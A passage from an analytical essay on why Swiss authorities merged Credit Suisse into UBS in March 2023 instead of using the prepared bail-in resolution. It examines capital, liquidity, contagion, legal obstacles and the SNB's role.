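A more basic objection is to FINMA's principle that resolution is a last resort. The state supported UBS's private offer by lending money, promising to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses and suspending the shareholders' votes by decree. The day after the announcement, the Geneva law professor Luc Thévenoz (2023), in *Innovationen im Überfluss bei der Rettung der Credit Suisse*, described the measures as a significant departure from the principles that had guided the regulation of large banks since 2008. The FSB also noted that the losses did not follow the order that applies in a resolution. If a government may use public money to make a private offer look safer than resolution, resolution may never be used. The principle needs some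 limit on how much support the alternative may receive, and the authorities have not named one.

### The plan was workable, but the authorities were cautious and unprepared

The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from people who had helped prepare the resolution or had expected to lose money in it. In the spring and summer of 2023, the Expert Group held fifteen interviews with institutions and individuals involved in managing the crisis. It reported that the main foreign supervisors had known the global plan well and had rehearsed it, and that abandoning the plan caused "surprise, or even disappointment". Representatives of those authorities said the preparation had been sufficient and they would have recognised and supported a resolution.

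The market had also generally expected Credit Suisse to enter resolution, according to representatives of 13 large global investors whom the FSB interviewed in July 2023 for its own review. They said the market had expected shareholders and holders of bail-in bonds to bear losses in the legal order. They also saw the failure as specific to Credit Suisse, whose business model had been in difficulty for years, rather than as a sign of wider trouble at banks. This is a small group, and they spoke four months later, when they knew that no wider crisis had followed. Even so, their account is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bail-in would have shocked the bondholders.

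The Expert Group thought it likely that the authorities were more cautious because no country had ever resolved a G-SIB. The first to try would carry most of the risk, while every other country would learn from the result. The FSB observed that a successful resolution could have shown markets clearly that the framework achieves its aims. That would have been valuable to regulators in Washington, London and Frankfurt, but a Swiss minister could not weigh it against the possible collapse of the Swiss payment system. On this view the caution was understandable, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the plan, and it should fade once some country has resolved a G-SIB.

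The most important gap in preparation may have been that FINMA had prepared only one way of resolving the whole group. Its plan was an open-bank bail-in, which keeps the existing holding company in operation. The authority has only a weekend to set the terms for converting bonds into shares, so any legal doubt about issuing those shares to American investors becomes urgent. American plans use a closed-bank bail-in instead. The authority moves the operating companies into a temporary bridge bank and leaves the old shareholders in the failed holding company. Creditors receive shares in the bridge bank later, after the authority has had time to value it and settle their claims. In the meantime, the authority can sell a subsidiary, some of the assets or the entire bank.

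Swiss law allowed FINMA to use either method. The Expert Group suggested that inflexibility may have been one reason the authorities did not carry out the plan. It also suggested that a bridge bank might have given FINMA time to reduce the legal risks and consider a merger or partial sale within the resolution.

Such a combination would have given the ministers a third option. They compared a merger, which brought in a strong owner but protected most creditors, with a bail-in, which imposed losses on creditors but left Credit Suisse on its own. The FSB describes an intermediate course in which FINMA would have written off the shares, the AT1 bonds and other subordinated capital, imposed some losses on the holders of the bail-in bonds, and transferred the bank to a merger partner. Clients would still have heard on Monday that a stronger bank was taking over. Like the other two options, this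 course would have needed emergency law and public loans. But FINMA had not planned for it, so it was not ready to use that weekend.

Another gap concerns the risk that the authorities cited. The FSB's standard expects an authority choosing a bank's resolution strategy to have assessed how that strategy would affect the financial system in bad market conditions. Large banks seldom get into difficulty when everything else is calm. If a bail-in was too dangerous in the unsettled markets of March 2023, then a plan centred on a bail-in was unsuitable for the conditions in which FINMA was most likely to need it. The FSB drew a milder version of this lesson, recommending that authorities better understand how a bail-in would affect markets. Those who think the plan was workable can reply that the danger was never as great as the ministers feared. Either way, the authorities could have studied the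 risk years earlier instead of having to judge it over a weekend.

In its September 2023 report, the Expert Group also complained that the authorities had not justified their decision in detail. They had cited "execution risks" and the danger of a financial crisis, and had said that the takeover was the better solution. But FINMA, the SNB and the finance ministry had not published a joint review or a transparent account of how they had weighed the options. Outsiders could not even tell who had made the decision and who had influenced it. The group's first recommendation on crisis management was that the three authorities explain their reasoning, which a committee of the lower house of parliament had already called for.

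This complaint dates from 2023, before the Federal Council adopted its report on the rules for large banks in April 2024 and the parliamentary inquiry reported that December. The original silence still matters for this explanation, because an authority that has carefully compared a bail-in with a merger should be able to publish the comparison afterwards, at least in outline. The account the Federal Council sent to parliament in March 2023, at least as the SNB summarised it, lists dangers without estimating how likely they were or comparing them with the dangers of the merger.

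The Expert Group was more cautious than its evidence might suggest. It welcomed the takeover, which it thought had quickly calmed the situation and contributed substantially to global financial stability, and it accepted that a merger carried comparatively few execution risks. Most of its interviewees thought that the risks of a bail-in could be overcome and that the danger of a financial crisis was much smaller than the SNB and the finance ministry had claimed, but the group added that a more pessimistic assessment also seemed justifiable. It concluded overall that the decision against resolution did not prove that the planning had failed. It left open whether the plan could have worked in principle, or whether the authorities had judged it unrealistic or too risky.

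That restraint seems right, because neither the interviewees' confidence nor the Swiss authorities' can replace evidence about what the bail-in would have done. The foreign supervisors interviewed had spent months preparing the resolution and had a professional interest in its being usable. They also risked little by being confident. A wider crisis would have hurt them, but they would not have had to answer to the Swiss parliament if clients had kept withdrawing money on Monday. The Swiss authorities, having chosen the merger, had an incentive to describe the alternative as dangerous.

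### No government will bail in a global bank

Tarullo's August 2023 opinion contains the fullest argument for this view. From 2009 to 2017 he was the Federal Reserve governor responsible for overseeing supervision and regulation, and for four of those years he chaired the FSB's committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation. He says that many global banks have produced plans that appear credible and that the authorities have prepared their procedures carefully, but he doubts that any government would use the plans.

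Tarullo points out that nobody has tested resolution procedures on a global bank. When such a bank meets the conditions for resolution, ministers and central bankers have to decide whether to try them, probably while the rest of the financial system is already under strain. They may then decide that even a modest chance of the failure spreading and causing a full crisis is too dangerous. Tarullo thought the Swiss authorities seemed to have reached precisely this view in March 2023.

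By this reasoning, even a government that was 99% sure of its resolution plan would have chosen the merger, as a rough calculation shows. In her first interview after the takeover, Keller-Sutter cited expert estimates that a disorderly bankruptcy of Credit Suisse could have cost as much as twice Swiss annual output. That output is about CHF 800 billion, so the damage could have reached about CHF 1,600 billion. Suppose that a bail-in had a 1% chance of ending in such a bankruptcy and that the merger was perfectly safe. The expected damage from the bail-in would then be CHF 16 billion. The state needed to lend or guarantee large sums in either case, so the main extra public cost of the merger was the loss guarantee, which could not exceed CHF 9 billion.

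The figures are crude, and the estimate of the damage may be far too high. But the result holds for a wide range of numbers, and it does not depend on anyone being timid or badly prepared. The calculation also leaves out the long-term harms of a rescue, such as investors expecting the state to step in again and the creation of an even larger bank. Those harms fall on later governments. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A government gains by promising in advance that creditors will bear the losses, then gains by breaking that promise when a crisis comes.

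Tarullo adds a reason why the fear may be justified. A plan can look credible "in an arithmetic sense" because the bank has enough liquid assets to meet the expected withdrawals and enough debt to convert into capital. But clients and trading partners may still leave because they do not know what condition the bank is in or what will happen to it. Revenue then falls, and the bank has to sell assets at a loss even if it is still solvent on paper. Past a certain point nobody can reverse the decline, and the bank has lost its business even if it still owns good loans and government bonds. The growing likelihood of a resolution could start this process before any authority acts.

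He called the argument probabilistic and accepted that a government might well resolve a global bank. He thought good planning makes this more likely, at least marginally. He also thought a global bank could fail for reasons of its own while markets were calm, though he considered this less likely. He advised Switzerland to put at least as much effort into keeping UBS from failing as into planning its resolution.

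Keller-Sutter seemed to confirm the pessimistic view within a week of the takeover. On 25 March 2023 the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ) published her first interview since the crisis, and the *Financial Times* ran a much shorter account in English the same day. That account, preserved in Today in the Markets' *Rules for winding up big banks do not work*, opens with the minister's statement that the global regime for big banks does not work. The Expert Group noted that this message spread widely and attracted attention abroad.

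The quotations from the interview are more qualified than the headlines. Mollman (2023) quoted her at greater length in *Fortune*, under the similar headline *The ‘too big to fail’ regime for banks just doesn’t work*. She said that, in her personal view, a global bank of this importance "cannot simply be wound up according to the ‘too big to fail’ plan". She added that doing so would be legally possible but would in practice cause considerable economic damage. "Does not work" is the newspapers' paraphrase and appears in none of the sentences they quote. Moneycab (2023), a Swiss business site, summarised the same interview in German, describing the rules as "bedingt geeignet" (suitable only up to a point) for global banks. Even the *Financial Times* reported that she had found the capital buffers and other extra rules useful in times of stress.

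The English accounts also differ over what would have caused the crisis she feared. In the *Financial Times*, the cause was following the official emergency procedures. In Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Wouldn’t Have Lasted Another Day, Minister Says*, it was the crash of Credit Suisse. In *Fortune*, Mollman quotes her as saying that either a restructuring or a liquidation would have caused major upheaval in international markets. Only the *Financial Times* and *Fortune* versions count against the prepared bail-in. Bloomberg's is compatible with the view that a controlled resolution would have been much safer than a crash.

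The shortened version of Keller-Sutter's remarks exaggerated, but the longer quotations still support the pessimistic explanation. Her remark that the weekend was "clearly not the moment for experiments" could apply only to that week. Her conclusion about globally active banks is more general, and she was the minister whose department would have had to ask for the guarantees that a resolution needed. She also mentioned the risk of Switzerland becoming the first country to wind down such a bank, a risk any other country would also face until one had done it. However, she was defending a week-old decision that was unpopular at home, and a politician in that position has reason to say that there was no alternative. She denied that the United States had forced the choice on her.

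Her later remarks do not settle what she believes. *Gegen Krisen ist ein Kraut gewachsen* (Eisenring, 2023) reports that she said in August 2023 that the authorities had adapted their instruments to the previous crisis, but the next one was quite different and the instruments again did not fit. That would suggest that plans always lag behind crises. By June 2024, however, she was urging international authorities to consider the legal risks of winding up a global bank, according to *Swiss finmin flags legal risks to winding up global banks* (Reuters, 2024). Lawmakers and regulators can reduce legal risks, so this complaint fits better with the view that the preparations had gaps. She has also said that Switzerland must make it possible for a large bank to fail without dragging down the country, which would be a pointless aim if she thought no government would ever let that happen.

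Academic critics have pointed to the repeated rescues rather than to the minister's words. In a University of St.Gallen report commissioned by the finance ministry, Manuel Ammann and two colleagues observed that within 15 years both large Swiss banks had needed state help to avoid bankruptcy, although the rules written after the first rescue were meant to prevent another. They also recommended adding an option to the law that would let the state take over an insolvent large bank without compensating the shareholders and write off its AT1 bonds, but leave the bail-in bonds untouched. This would give the government a legal way around the bail-in. The Expert Group called public ownership of an entire bank "a dangerous step back", partly because the state would take on the risks while the creditors who had agreed to bear losses kept their claims.

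The economist Aymo Brunetti, whom many in Switzerland regard as the father of its rules for large banks, was harsher about the decision. In The Swiss Times' *CS crisis* (2024), he called the emergency operation a "first-class fall from grace" that had severely weakened the credibility of the rules. This extends the pessimistic argument. Investors who have seen one government avoid a bail-in will expect the next to do the same. A bail-in would then surprise them and be more disruptive, which gives the next government a stronger reason to avoid it. The Expert Group found some sign of this abroad. Several interviewees said that certain foreign supervisors now had less confidence that Switzerland would be able and willing to resolve UBS. Brunetti still regarded a convincing plan for UBS as indispensable and thought that, without one, the bank should move its headquarters abroad.

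A single case cannot establish a claim about all governments. In March 2023 the Swiss had a willing domestic buyer of roughly the right size, and a government without one might have signed the resolution order. The pessimists also need to say in advance what would prove them wrong. Otherwise, if some government does bail in a large bank, they may be tempted to reply that the bank was not global enough or that the markets were unusually calm. Tarullo avoids this problem by speaking of likelihoods, but his version is also more compatible with the view that better planning could help than the slogan that the rules do not work.

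### Where the explanations disagree

Much of the disagreement is about facts, starting with whether the bail-in would have worked. The view that the plan was workable is right only if the bail-in had good prospects, given what the authorities knew that Sunday. The authorities' own account requires only that the bail-in was riskier than the merger, so it could hold even if the plan had an 80% chance of success. The pessimistic view could be true whether or not the bail-in would have worked, because a government can shrink from a measure that would have succeeded.

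It also matters who could decide on a resolution. FINMA has the legal power to order one and says it would have done so if the merger talks had failed. If it could have acted alone, the finance minister's doubts mattered little, and FINMA's readiness is strong evidence against the claim that no government would go through with a resolution. But a resolution also needed loans from the SNB and a state guarantee. If the SNB or the Federal Council could have stopped it by withholding this support, their opinion of bail-ins matters more than the documents FINMA had ready.

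The three explanations imply different things about what a government would do in a future crisis. If the authorities are right, it will use its plan when there is no acceptable buyer. If the problem was caution and missing preparation, it will use the plan once it has a liquidity backstop, several tested options and perhaps another country's example to follow. If the pessimists are right, it will find another way out, such as state ownership or a subsidised foreign buyer, however good the plan is. Another Swiss crisis would test these predictions more directly than the last one did, because Switzerland no longer has a second global bank that could take over UBS.

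## Whether the prepared bail-in would have worked

For the bail-in to work, Credit Suisse would have had to open on Monday, 20 March, with enough capital, pay every client and trading partner who wanted to leave, and keep enough of the others to have a business worth restructuring. Other banks would also have had to get through the week without a panic. FINMA could calculate the capital in advance, but it had to guess how clients and markets would behave.

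### Capital

According to the FSB, FINMA's two valuations implied that Credit Suisse would have reopened after a full bail-in with CET1 of about 44% of risk-weighted assets. The bank's accounts for the end of 2022 allow a rough check. They show CET1 of about CHF 35 billion and risk-weighted assets of about CHF 250 billion, a ratio of 14.1%. The Expert Group on Banking Stability puts the AT1 bonds at about CHF 16 billion and the bail-in bonds at CHF 57 billion. Cancelling this debt would have increased equity by the same amount, because the bank's assets would have stayed the same. Wiping out the old shareholders would not have reduced the total, since their equity would have passed to the new owners. CET1 would therefore have risen to about CHF 108 billion, or 43% of risk-weighted assets.

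| Step | CHF billion |
|---|---|
| CET1 at the end of 2022 | 35 |
| AT1 bonds written off | +16 |
| Bail-in bonds converted into shares | +57 |
| CET1 after the bail-in | 108 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 250 |
| CET1 as a share of risk-weighted assets | 43% |

The result is one point below FINMA's estimate. Risk-weighted assets of CHF 246 billion instead of 250 billion would explain the difference, and Credit Suisse was shrinking at the time.

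The bail-in would have left the bank with a very large buffer. Under the Swiss requirement at the end of 2019, which was 10% CET1 and 4.3% AT1, the resolved bank would have needed about CHF 36 billion, all of it in CET1 because it would have had no AT1 bonds left. It could have lost another CHF 72 billion before falling short. Credit Suisse lost CHF 7.3 billion in 2022.

The estimate relies on book values, which investors did not believe. At the end of 2022, Credit Suisse's market value was CHF 11 billion, about CHF 33 billion below its book value. Part of that gap probably reflected poor earnings prospects rather than bad assets. But even if FINMA had written off the full CHF 33 billion, CET1 after the bail-in would still have been about 30% of risk-weighted assets.

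FINMA could have reopened the bank on Monday with a CET1 ratio below 44%. Writing off the AT1 bonds alone would have raised the ratio to about 20%, and every CHF 10 billion of converted bonds would have added four percentage points. The FSB explains that a partial bail-in might have been enough for the first day. However, the bank could then have used up the new capital while trying to rebuild its brand and business model. FINMA knew it could use the bail-in bonds only once. If the merger had failed to stabilise the bank, those bonds would still have been available to protect creditors, whereas after a failed restructuring the only remaining option would have been bankruptcy.

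The group's ratio also looked better than that of Credit Suisse AG, the parent bank between the holding company and the operating subsidiaries. FINMA calls the parent bank the weakest link in the group. It blames capital relief that lawmakers had required it to grant since 2013, and a 2017 rule on the treatment of stakes in subsidiaries that worsened the problem during the crisis. A bail-in would have helped the parent bank too, because the holding company could have passed the new capital down by cancelling its loans to the bank. The plan seems unlikely to have failed for lack of capital, at least in the first months.

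### Liquidity

The bail-in would not have brought in any cash, as FINMA acknowledges, so the bank would have depended on the SNB. The limits on the SNB's facilities came to CHF 250 billion, and the bank had borrowed CHF 68 billion by Friday evening, which left CHF 182 billion. The official accounts differ on how much of this a bank in resolution would have received. The FSB mentions only the public liquidity backstop of CHF 100 billion, while FINMA lists ELA+ as well. The table shows how long each amount would have lasted at three rates of outflow.

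| Pace of outflows | CHF billion a day | Backstop alone (100 billion) | All unused credit (182 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of October 2022, upper estimate | 15 | 7 days | 12 days |
| Thursday, 16 March 2023 | 17 | 6 days | 11 days |
| Credit Suisse's own forecast for the next three days | 33 | 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

The bank's forecast covered more than withdrawals, and some of the other demands would have come only once.

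The credit looks more adequate when compared with the deposits. Clients had CHF 370 billion on deposit at the end of September 2022. They withdrew CHF 138 billion by the end of December and about CHF 45 billion in the week of 13 March. If one ignores the smaller movements in between, about CHF 187 billion remained. The unused credit would have covered nearly all of that, and the backstop alone just over half. But the FSB notes that, besides meeting withdrawals, Credit Suisse had to hand over liquid assets to secure its payments and its trades at clearing houses.

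Credit Suisse drew CHF 100 billion on the Monday after the takeover announcement alone, partly as a precaution, even though outflows fell sharply. The authorities would have had to expect the bank to need at least as much after a bail-in, so the backstop alone might not have been enough. With ELA+ as well, the bank would probably not have run out of cash in the first week.

Credit Suisse ran short even though it had held CHF 230 billion of liquid assets the previous September, and the withdrawals of the following quarter would still have left about 90 billion. A banking group cannot move all its liquid assets to the units that need them, and Credit Suisse had the same problem with the collateral it needed for central bank loans. The SNB lends emergency liquidity to whichever company in the group has posted the collateral. According to the Expert Group, most of these loans went to the Swiss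 subsidiary. The parent bank, which owned the foreign units, had very little collateral that the SNB would accept.

The Swiss subsidiary could lend only limited amounts to the parent bank, because the Swiss emergency plan required it to be able to keep its essential functions running if the rest of the group failed. This safeguard for the fallback strategy made it harder to fund the whole group, which the main strategy was supposed to save. ELA+ avoided this problem because it let the SNB lend directly to the parent bank without collateral.

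The Expert Group also criticised the SNB's lending terms. It concluded from its interviews that the SNB accepted only certain liquid securities and Swiss mortgages that were transferable and free of other claims. The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank accept a wider range, including some loans that are hard to sell. The SNB also lent much less than the collateral was worth. In July 2023 it told banks that its loans against mortgages should remain fully covered even if property prices fell by 35%. Bluewin's *What you need to know about the PUK report* says the parliamentary committee (PUK in German) also found the SNB too cautious as lender of last resort.

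The public liquidity backstop was meant for a bank that had run out of acceptable collateral. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Canada and the European Union all had some version of one. Switzerland had only a draft amendment to its Banking Act, and the public consultation on it ended on 21 June 2023, three months after the takeover. In a summary of its inquiry, the Swiss Parliament (2024) said the Federal Council had been too hesitant, particularly over the backstop. It described this as part of a pattern in which the government had repeatedly given large banks more time to comply with new rules and had suggested delaying international standards.

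The lack of a backstop law did more damage during the run than it would have done to a bail-in. The FSB reports that the draft law enabled the government to introduce the backstop quickly by emergency decree, and that FINMA had been able to tell foreign authorities that the money would very probably be available. But a backstop can reassure clients only if they know about it, and the government kept its ordinance secret until Sunday. Clients who withdrew CHF 10 billion on Friday did not know that the government had created two new kinds of credit the evening before. The parliamentary committee thought a backstop already in force could have eased the panic.

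### Whether clients would have stayed

Central bank loans would have let Credit Suisse pay the clients who left, but the bank also needed to give the others a reason to stay, and more capital was not an obvious one. Even without the bail-in, holders of shares, AT1 bonds and bail-in bonds stood to lose about CHF 108 billion before depositors at the operating banks lost anything. Clients had left despite this protection, and the bail-in would have converted the full amount into equity without adding to it. In that sense, they would have been no better protected than before.

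Equity absorbs losses automatically, but bail-in bonds protect depositors only if the authority converts them in time and foreign courts accept the conversion. Until then, depositors may reasonably fear that the authorities will hesitate, or freeze their money while they decide. A completed bail-in would have removed this uncertainty, although some clients might have taken the bail-in as proof that the bank was finished.

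The run provides some indirect evidence that a bail-in might have failed. FINMA and the SNB publicly said that the bank had enough capital, and the next day withdrawals rose from CHF 13.2 billion to 17.1 billion. This is not proof, because an official statement is much weaker than a recapitalisation with new management.

In its analysis of the crisis, FINMA (2023) attributed the loss of confidence to poor implementation of the bank's strategy, repeated scandals and management errors. The resolution plan addressed these problems through a new chair and a change of strategy. Ermotti was a plausible candidate for restoring confidence, since he had run the bank's main rival. A new strategy was less likely to reassure clients quickly, because Credit Suisse had already announced several.

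The type of client also mattered. The Expert Group found that the run took place in private banking and mainly involved very wealthy customers, whose deposits were largely uninsured. When such customers end a portfolio management contract, the bank loses their commissions as well as their cash. Tarullo points out that reported capital reflects only past losses and income. As clients leave, future income falls, and the remaining clients can see that capital will eventually fall too. A capital ratio of 44% would have postponed this problem for a long time, but would not have brought in new business.

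The run of October 2022 is the best evidence that the bail-in could have worked. Credit Suisse lost more than a third of its deposits that quarter, yet the outflows slowed without a takeover, a bail-in or a central bank loan. By early 2023 investors were buying its long-term bonds again. So a run on this bank could die down while it remained independent. The March run, however, was the second in six months, and several American banks had just failed.

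The takeover stopped the run, but that outcome does not show which part of the rescue restored confidence. The Swiss *Federal Council report on banking stability* (2024) lists the SNB's liquidity assistance and the announcement of the takeover among the things that averted the collapse. The announcement came with a public backstop and the write-off of the AT1 bonds, which by itself raised CET1 to about 20% of risk-weighted assets. A bail-in would have provided the liquidity assistance and much more capital, but not a takeover by UBS. The FSB observed that in several of the 2023 bank failures, a takeover by a large bank that markets considered strong appeared to be an important factor in restoring confidence.

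Withdrawals would probably have been heavier after a bail-in than they were after the merger. With access to all the unused credit, Credit Suisse could have paid them for a week or more, and the SNB would have become one of its largest creditors. Either a quick recovery or a collapse on the first day seems unlikely. More plausibly, the bank would have stayed solvent but become much smaller, keeping its Swiss business and losing a good part of its international wealth management. It is unclear whether the authorities would have considered that a success. The economy would have kept its deposits, loans and payments, which is the purpose of resolution, but Switzerland would have lost much of a global bank.

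### Contagion

The SNB and the finance ministry feared that converting more than CHF 50 billion of debt would hurt other banks. According to the Expert Group, the bondholders could have got into difficulty, or investors could have decided they no longer wanted such bonds from any bank. Other banks would then have found it harder and more expensive to raise money, and investors would also have lost money on those bonds. The group considered this effect especially dangerous in fragile markets.

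The direct losses look manageable. The owners of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds were mostly institutions such as pension funds, insurers, investment funds and sovereign wealth funds, which supervisors expect to diversify. The FSB reports that Credit Suisse knew of no retail investors who held the bonds.

How much the institutions would have lost depends on the value of the new shares. At the end of 2022 the group's book value was about CHF 44 billion, and the bail-in would have raised it to about CHF 117 billion. If the market had kept valuing the bank at a quarter of its book value, the new shares would have been worth about CHF 29 billion, and the bondholders would have lost roughly half of their CHF 57 billion. If the market had instead kept valuing the bank at CHF 33 billion below book value, the shares would have been worth CHF 84 billion, and the bondholders would have made a profit.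 Neither assumption is a forecast, but they show that the bondholders would have been unlikely to lose the whole CHF 57 billion, since they would have owned a heavily capitalised bank.

The effect on other banks' bonds is harder to judge. Most of the Expert Group's interviewees were less worried than the SNB and the finance ministry, particularly in the case of Credit Suisse. Investors can infer little about the health of other banks from a competitor with obvious problems of its own.

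Market prices from the following days cannot settle the argument, because investors were reacting to a merger that left the bail-in bonds untouched. The nearest comparison is the AT1 bonds, which were written off completely. Their market value on 17 March was about CHF 5 billion, against a nominal value of 16 billion, so investors already expected to lose most of their money. Even so, the FSB records that the write-off led the Bank of England, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the euro area's Single Resolution Board to issue statements reassuring the market for such bonds.

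One can read this episode either way. If writing off CHF 16 billion of AT1 bonds unsettled investors in London and Hong Kong, converting another CHF 57 billion of bail-in bonds might have unsettled them more. But the AT1 holders lost everything while shareholders received CHF 3 billion, whereas the bail-in would have wiped out the shareholders first. Investors who had read their contracts would then have had less reason to fear that other countries might also change the order of losses. The authorities would have written off the AT1 bonds under every option, so the bail-in would have added danger only through the bail-in bonds and the larger loss to shareholders.

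The fear of contagion was therefore reasonable, but it was hard to separate from the doubts about whether clients would stay. If the conversion had been orderly and markets had been calm on Monday, investors would have had little reason to sell other banks' bonds. Most of the danger was that clients would keep leaving after the conversion, because investors would then have faced the possible bankruptcy of a global bank that had already used up its loss-absorbing debt.

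### Executing the bail-in

US securities law posed the most awkward technical problem. US investors held a significant share of the bail-in bonds, and the law protects them whatever the bond's currency or governing law, so FINMA's insistence on Swiss law and Swiss courts did not help. Under the Securities Act of 1933, exchanging the bonds for shares counts as a sale of the shares, which the issuer must either register with the SEC or show to be exempt.

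Registration was impossible over a weekend. The FSB explains that the bank would have needed a prospectus with detailed information about the bail-in and audited accounts that reflected its effects, which the SEC's staff would then have reviewed. That left the exemptions, none of which American lawmakers had written with bail-ins in mind. The most likely candidate, section 3(a)(9) of the act, has three conditions:

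- The same company must have issued the old bonds and the new shares.
- Only the existing bondholders may receive the new shares.
- Nobody may receive a commission for persuading investors to take part in the exchange.

FINMA's plan appears to fit these conditions fairly well, because Credit Suisse Group AG had issued the bonds and would also have issued the shares. But the SEC does not confirm an exemption in advance, so the bank had to rely on its American lawyers' opinion and would have had to defend it afterwards if anyone challenged it. No G-SIB had done such an exchange, so nobody knew how the SEC or an American court would judge it. The Expert Group reports that FINMA had worked closely with the SEC and was reasonably confident that the exemption applied. It adds that similar risks exist in Japan and possibly elsewhere.

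Even with an exemption, the bank would have had to follow the rules against fraud, which require an issuer to disclose whatever investors need to know to avoid being misled. Credit Suisse would therefore have had to publish up-to-date figures, such as a balance sheet showing the effect of the resolution. The SEC's staff thought a bank would struggle to compile these over a weekend without special preparation. Doing so would have been especially hard for Credit Suisse, which would have had to vouch for a new balance sheet five days after acknowledging, on 14 March, material weaknesses in its financial controls.

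These were real risks, but they mainly threatened the bank with lawsuits and compensation later, and would not have prevented the branches from opening on Monday. The FSB found that FINMA had developed a method it expected to comply with both Swiss and American law, and that the foreign authorities understood the method to be ready for use. FINMA itself expected to deal with some legal and operational problems after the resolution began. The authorities could reasonably have preferred a merger for this reason, but the legal risk alone does not make the bail-in unworkable.

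A bridge bank would have changed the legal problem without removing it. The exemption requires the bonds and the shares to come from the same issuer, so it would probably not have covered shares in a bridge bank, which would have been a new company. But the bridge bank could have issued its shares later, leaving time to register them.

The public message for Monday morning was a more serious weakness. According to the FSB, one of the Swiss authorities' main concerns was how to explain the bank's future clearly to the public that morning, based on the restructuring plan. FINMA had such a plan, and the foreign authorities were ready to coordinate what they said. But under the plan the bank itself would have had to reorient its business over several years, and the announcement could not have named a strong new owner. In 2021 and 2022 FINMA had listed restructuring after a bail-in among its unfinished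 tasks, and clients were likely to ask about that first.

Speed was a problem too. FINMA had reduced the time it needed to launch a resolution to five days, which was just enough because the acute phase of the run lasted from Wednesday to Sunday. In its list of lessons, FINMA said that future resolution plans must allow for faster bank runs and more crisis scenarios.

### A sale to UBS inside resolution

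The greatest doubt about the bail-in was whether it would restore trust in the bank, and a strong buyer might have removed that doubt. FINMA could have sold Credit Suisse to UBS as part of a resolution, with only a partial bail-in of the holding company's bonds. The FSB describes this intermediate course.

The bondholders' losses could have been modest. Writing down the bail-in bonds by CHF 9 billion, less than a sixth of the bondholders' claims, would have protected UBS as much as the federal loss guarantee did. If UBS had also kept the CHF 3 billion it paid to Credit Suisse's shareholders, a write-down of CHF 6 billion would have been enough. The taxpayer would not have needed to guarantee any of the losses, but the SNB would still have needed to make its loans, some of them with a federal guarantee.

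This course would also have eased some of the other difficulties. The bonds would have lost part of their value instead of turning into shares, so the American rules on selling new shares might not have applied. A write-down of a few billion would have alarmed holders of other banks' bonds less than a conversion of CHF 57 billion. If the sale had gone badly, most of the bail-in bonds would still have been available to absorb losses.

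FINMA did not concentrate on this option partly because it thought that using a power meant for smaller banks on a G-SIB for the first time would have created considerable legal and market uncertainty. It also considered a private agreement generally more efficient and more proportionate than a state order. The FSB adds that the authorities had not planned for such a transfer because of the bank's size and complexity.

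The argument from size is weaker than it looks, since UBS did take over the entire group. The private route was simpler because of its legal form. In the merger, UBS took over Credit Suisse's existing contracts with the agreement of both boards. A transfer by order would have required foreign authorities and courts to recognise a Swiss decision about business in their own countries, and FINMA had prepared them for a different decision. With a transfer, the government would still have had to suspend the UBS shareholders' vote by decree, and UBS's board could have refused to take part in a resolution that bondholders were likely to challenge.

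A further objection is that writing down the bail-in bonds would have been unfair to the bondholders. UBS was already paying CHF 3 billion for a bank with a book value of about CHF 44 billion, before counting the 16 billion gained from the AT1 bonds. It later gave up the state guarantee without claiming anything, so with hindsight the write-down would have given UBS more money at the bondholders' expense. FINMA could have dealt with this by giving the bondholders a right to be repaid if the losses did not occur, but there was no time that weekend to draft such a right and agree it with UBS.

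The authorities did have time earlier, since officials first discussed a takeover by UBS in October 2022. Over the next five months, FINMA prepared a bail-in and the bank prepared a sale, but as separate plans. The Expert Group notes that a bail-in would also have let the authorities sell parts of the bank gradually, with foreign bidders competing against UBS. Gradual sales would have been useful later, but they would not have presented clients with a new owner on the first morning.

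A prepared transfer order might have been most useful in Sunday's negotiations over the price. If FINMA had been able to transfer the bank to UBS by order, the government would not have needed to offer larger guarantees to get UBS to pay more. Officials could have told the bank's board that UBS would get the bank in any case and that Credit Suisse's shareholders would receive nothing.

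## Who could order the resolution, and who could block it

Swiss law makes FINMA solely responsible for starting and carrying out a bank's resolution. Legally, it could have signed the resolution order for Credit Suisse on 19 March 2023 without anyone's consent. But the resolved bank would have needed loans that only the SNB could make, and most of those loans depended on emergency law and a state guarantee, which FINMA did not control. The takeover needed much the same public support, as well as a willing buyer.

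| Body | What it alone could do | Effect of a refusal on 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| FINMA | Order the resolution, and confirm to the SNB that the bank was solvent | No resolution, and no ordinary emergency loans |
| SNB | Lend on the scale needed | The bank fails almost at once, with or without a bail-in |
| Federal Council | Issue emergency law and ask for guarantees | No state-guaranteed loans, and no suspension of shareholder votes |
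| Finance Delegation | Approve the guarantees on parliament's behalf | No public liquidity backstop and no loss guarantee |
| UBS's board | Agree to the takeover | No merger, unless the government forces one |

The limits on the SNB's facilities show roughly how much each refusal would have mattered. By Friday evening, Credit Suisse had not yet drawn CHF 182 billion of the total, made up of about 2 billion under the SNB's existing facilities, 80 billion under ELA+ and 100 billion under the backstop. The emergency ordinance of 16 March had already authorised ELA+, but the Finance Delegation did not approve the guarantee for the backstop until Sunday. Without that guarantee, the SNB could have lent at most CHF 82 billion more. Credit Suisse expected to need about CHF 33 billion a day at the start of the following week, so the money would have run out on Wednesday.

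### The SNB's de facto veto

The Expert Group on Banking Stability argued that the SNB can in effect veto any resolution. It is the only source of additional liquidity, it is not obliged to lend before or during a resolution, and it does not have to give reasons for its decision. The National Bank Act requires the SNB to contribute to the stability of the financial system, but forbids it to seek or accept instructions in doing so. The independence that protects its interest-rate decisions therefore also covers its decisions about lending to a failing bank. The group concluded that in practice nobody can hold the SNB accountable for these lending decisions.

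The group added that the SNB did not question the provision of liquidity during the Credit Suisse crisis. However, the SNB was lending to support a merger it favoured. FINMA never asked the SNB to fund a resolution that the SNB had advised against, so the crisis did not test the veto. According to the group, outsiders cannot tell whether FINMA could have started the resolution if the SNB and the finance ministry had disagreed with it.

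FINMA and the SNB could have disagreed over whether to order a resolution. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee reports that in December 2022 they differed over whether more liquidity could restore trust in the bank. The SNB thought that emergency loans and a backstop made sense after a sudden loss of confidence but could not cure a chronic one, and Credit Suisse's problem looked chronic by then. The SNB therefore had reason to doubt a bail-in, which would have left the bank dependent on SNB loans for as long as clients kept leaving.

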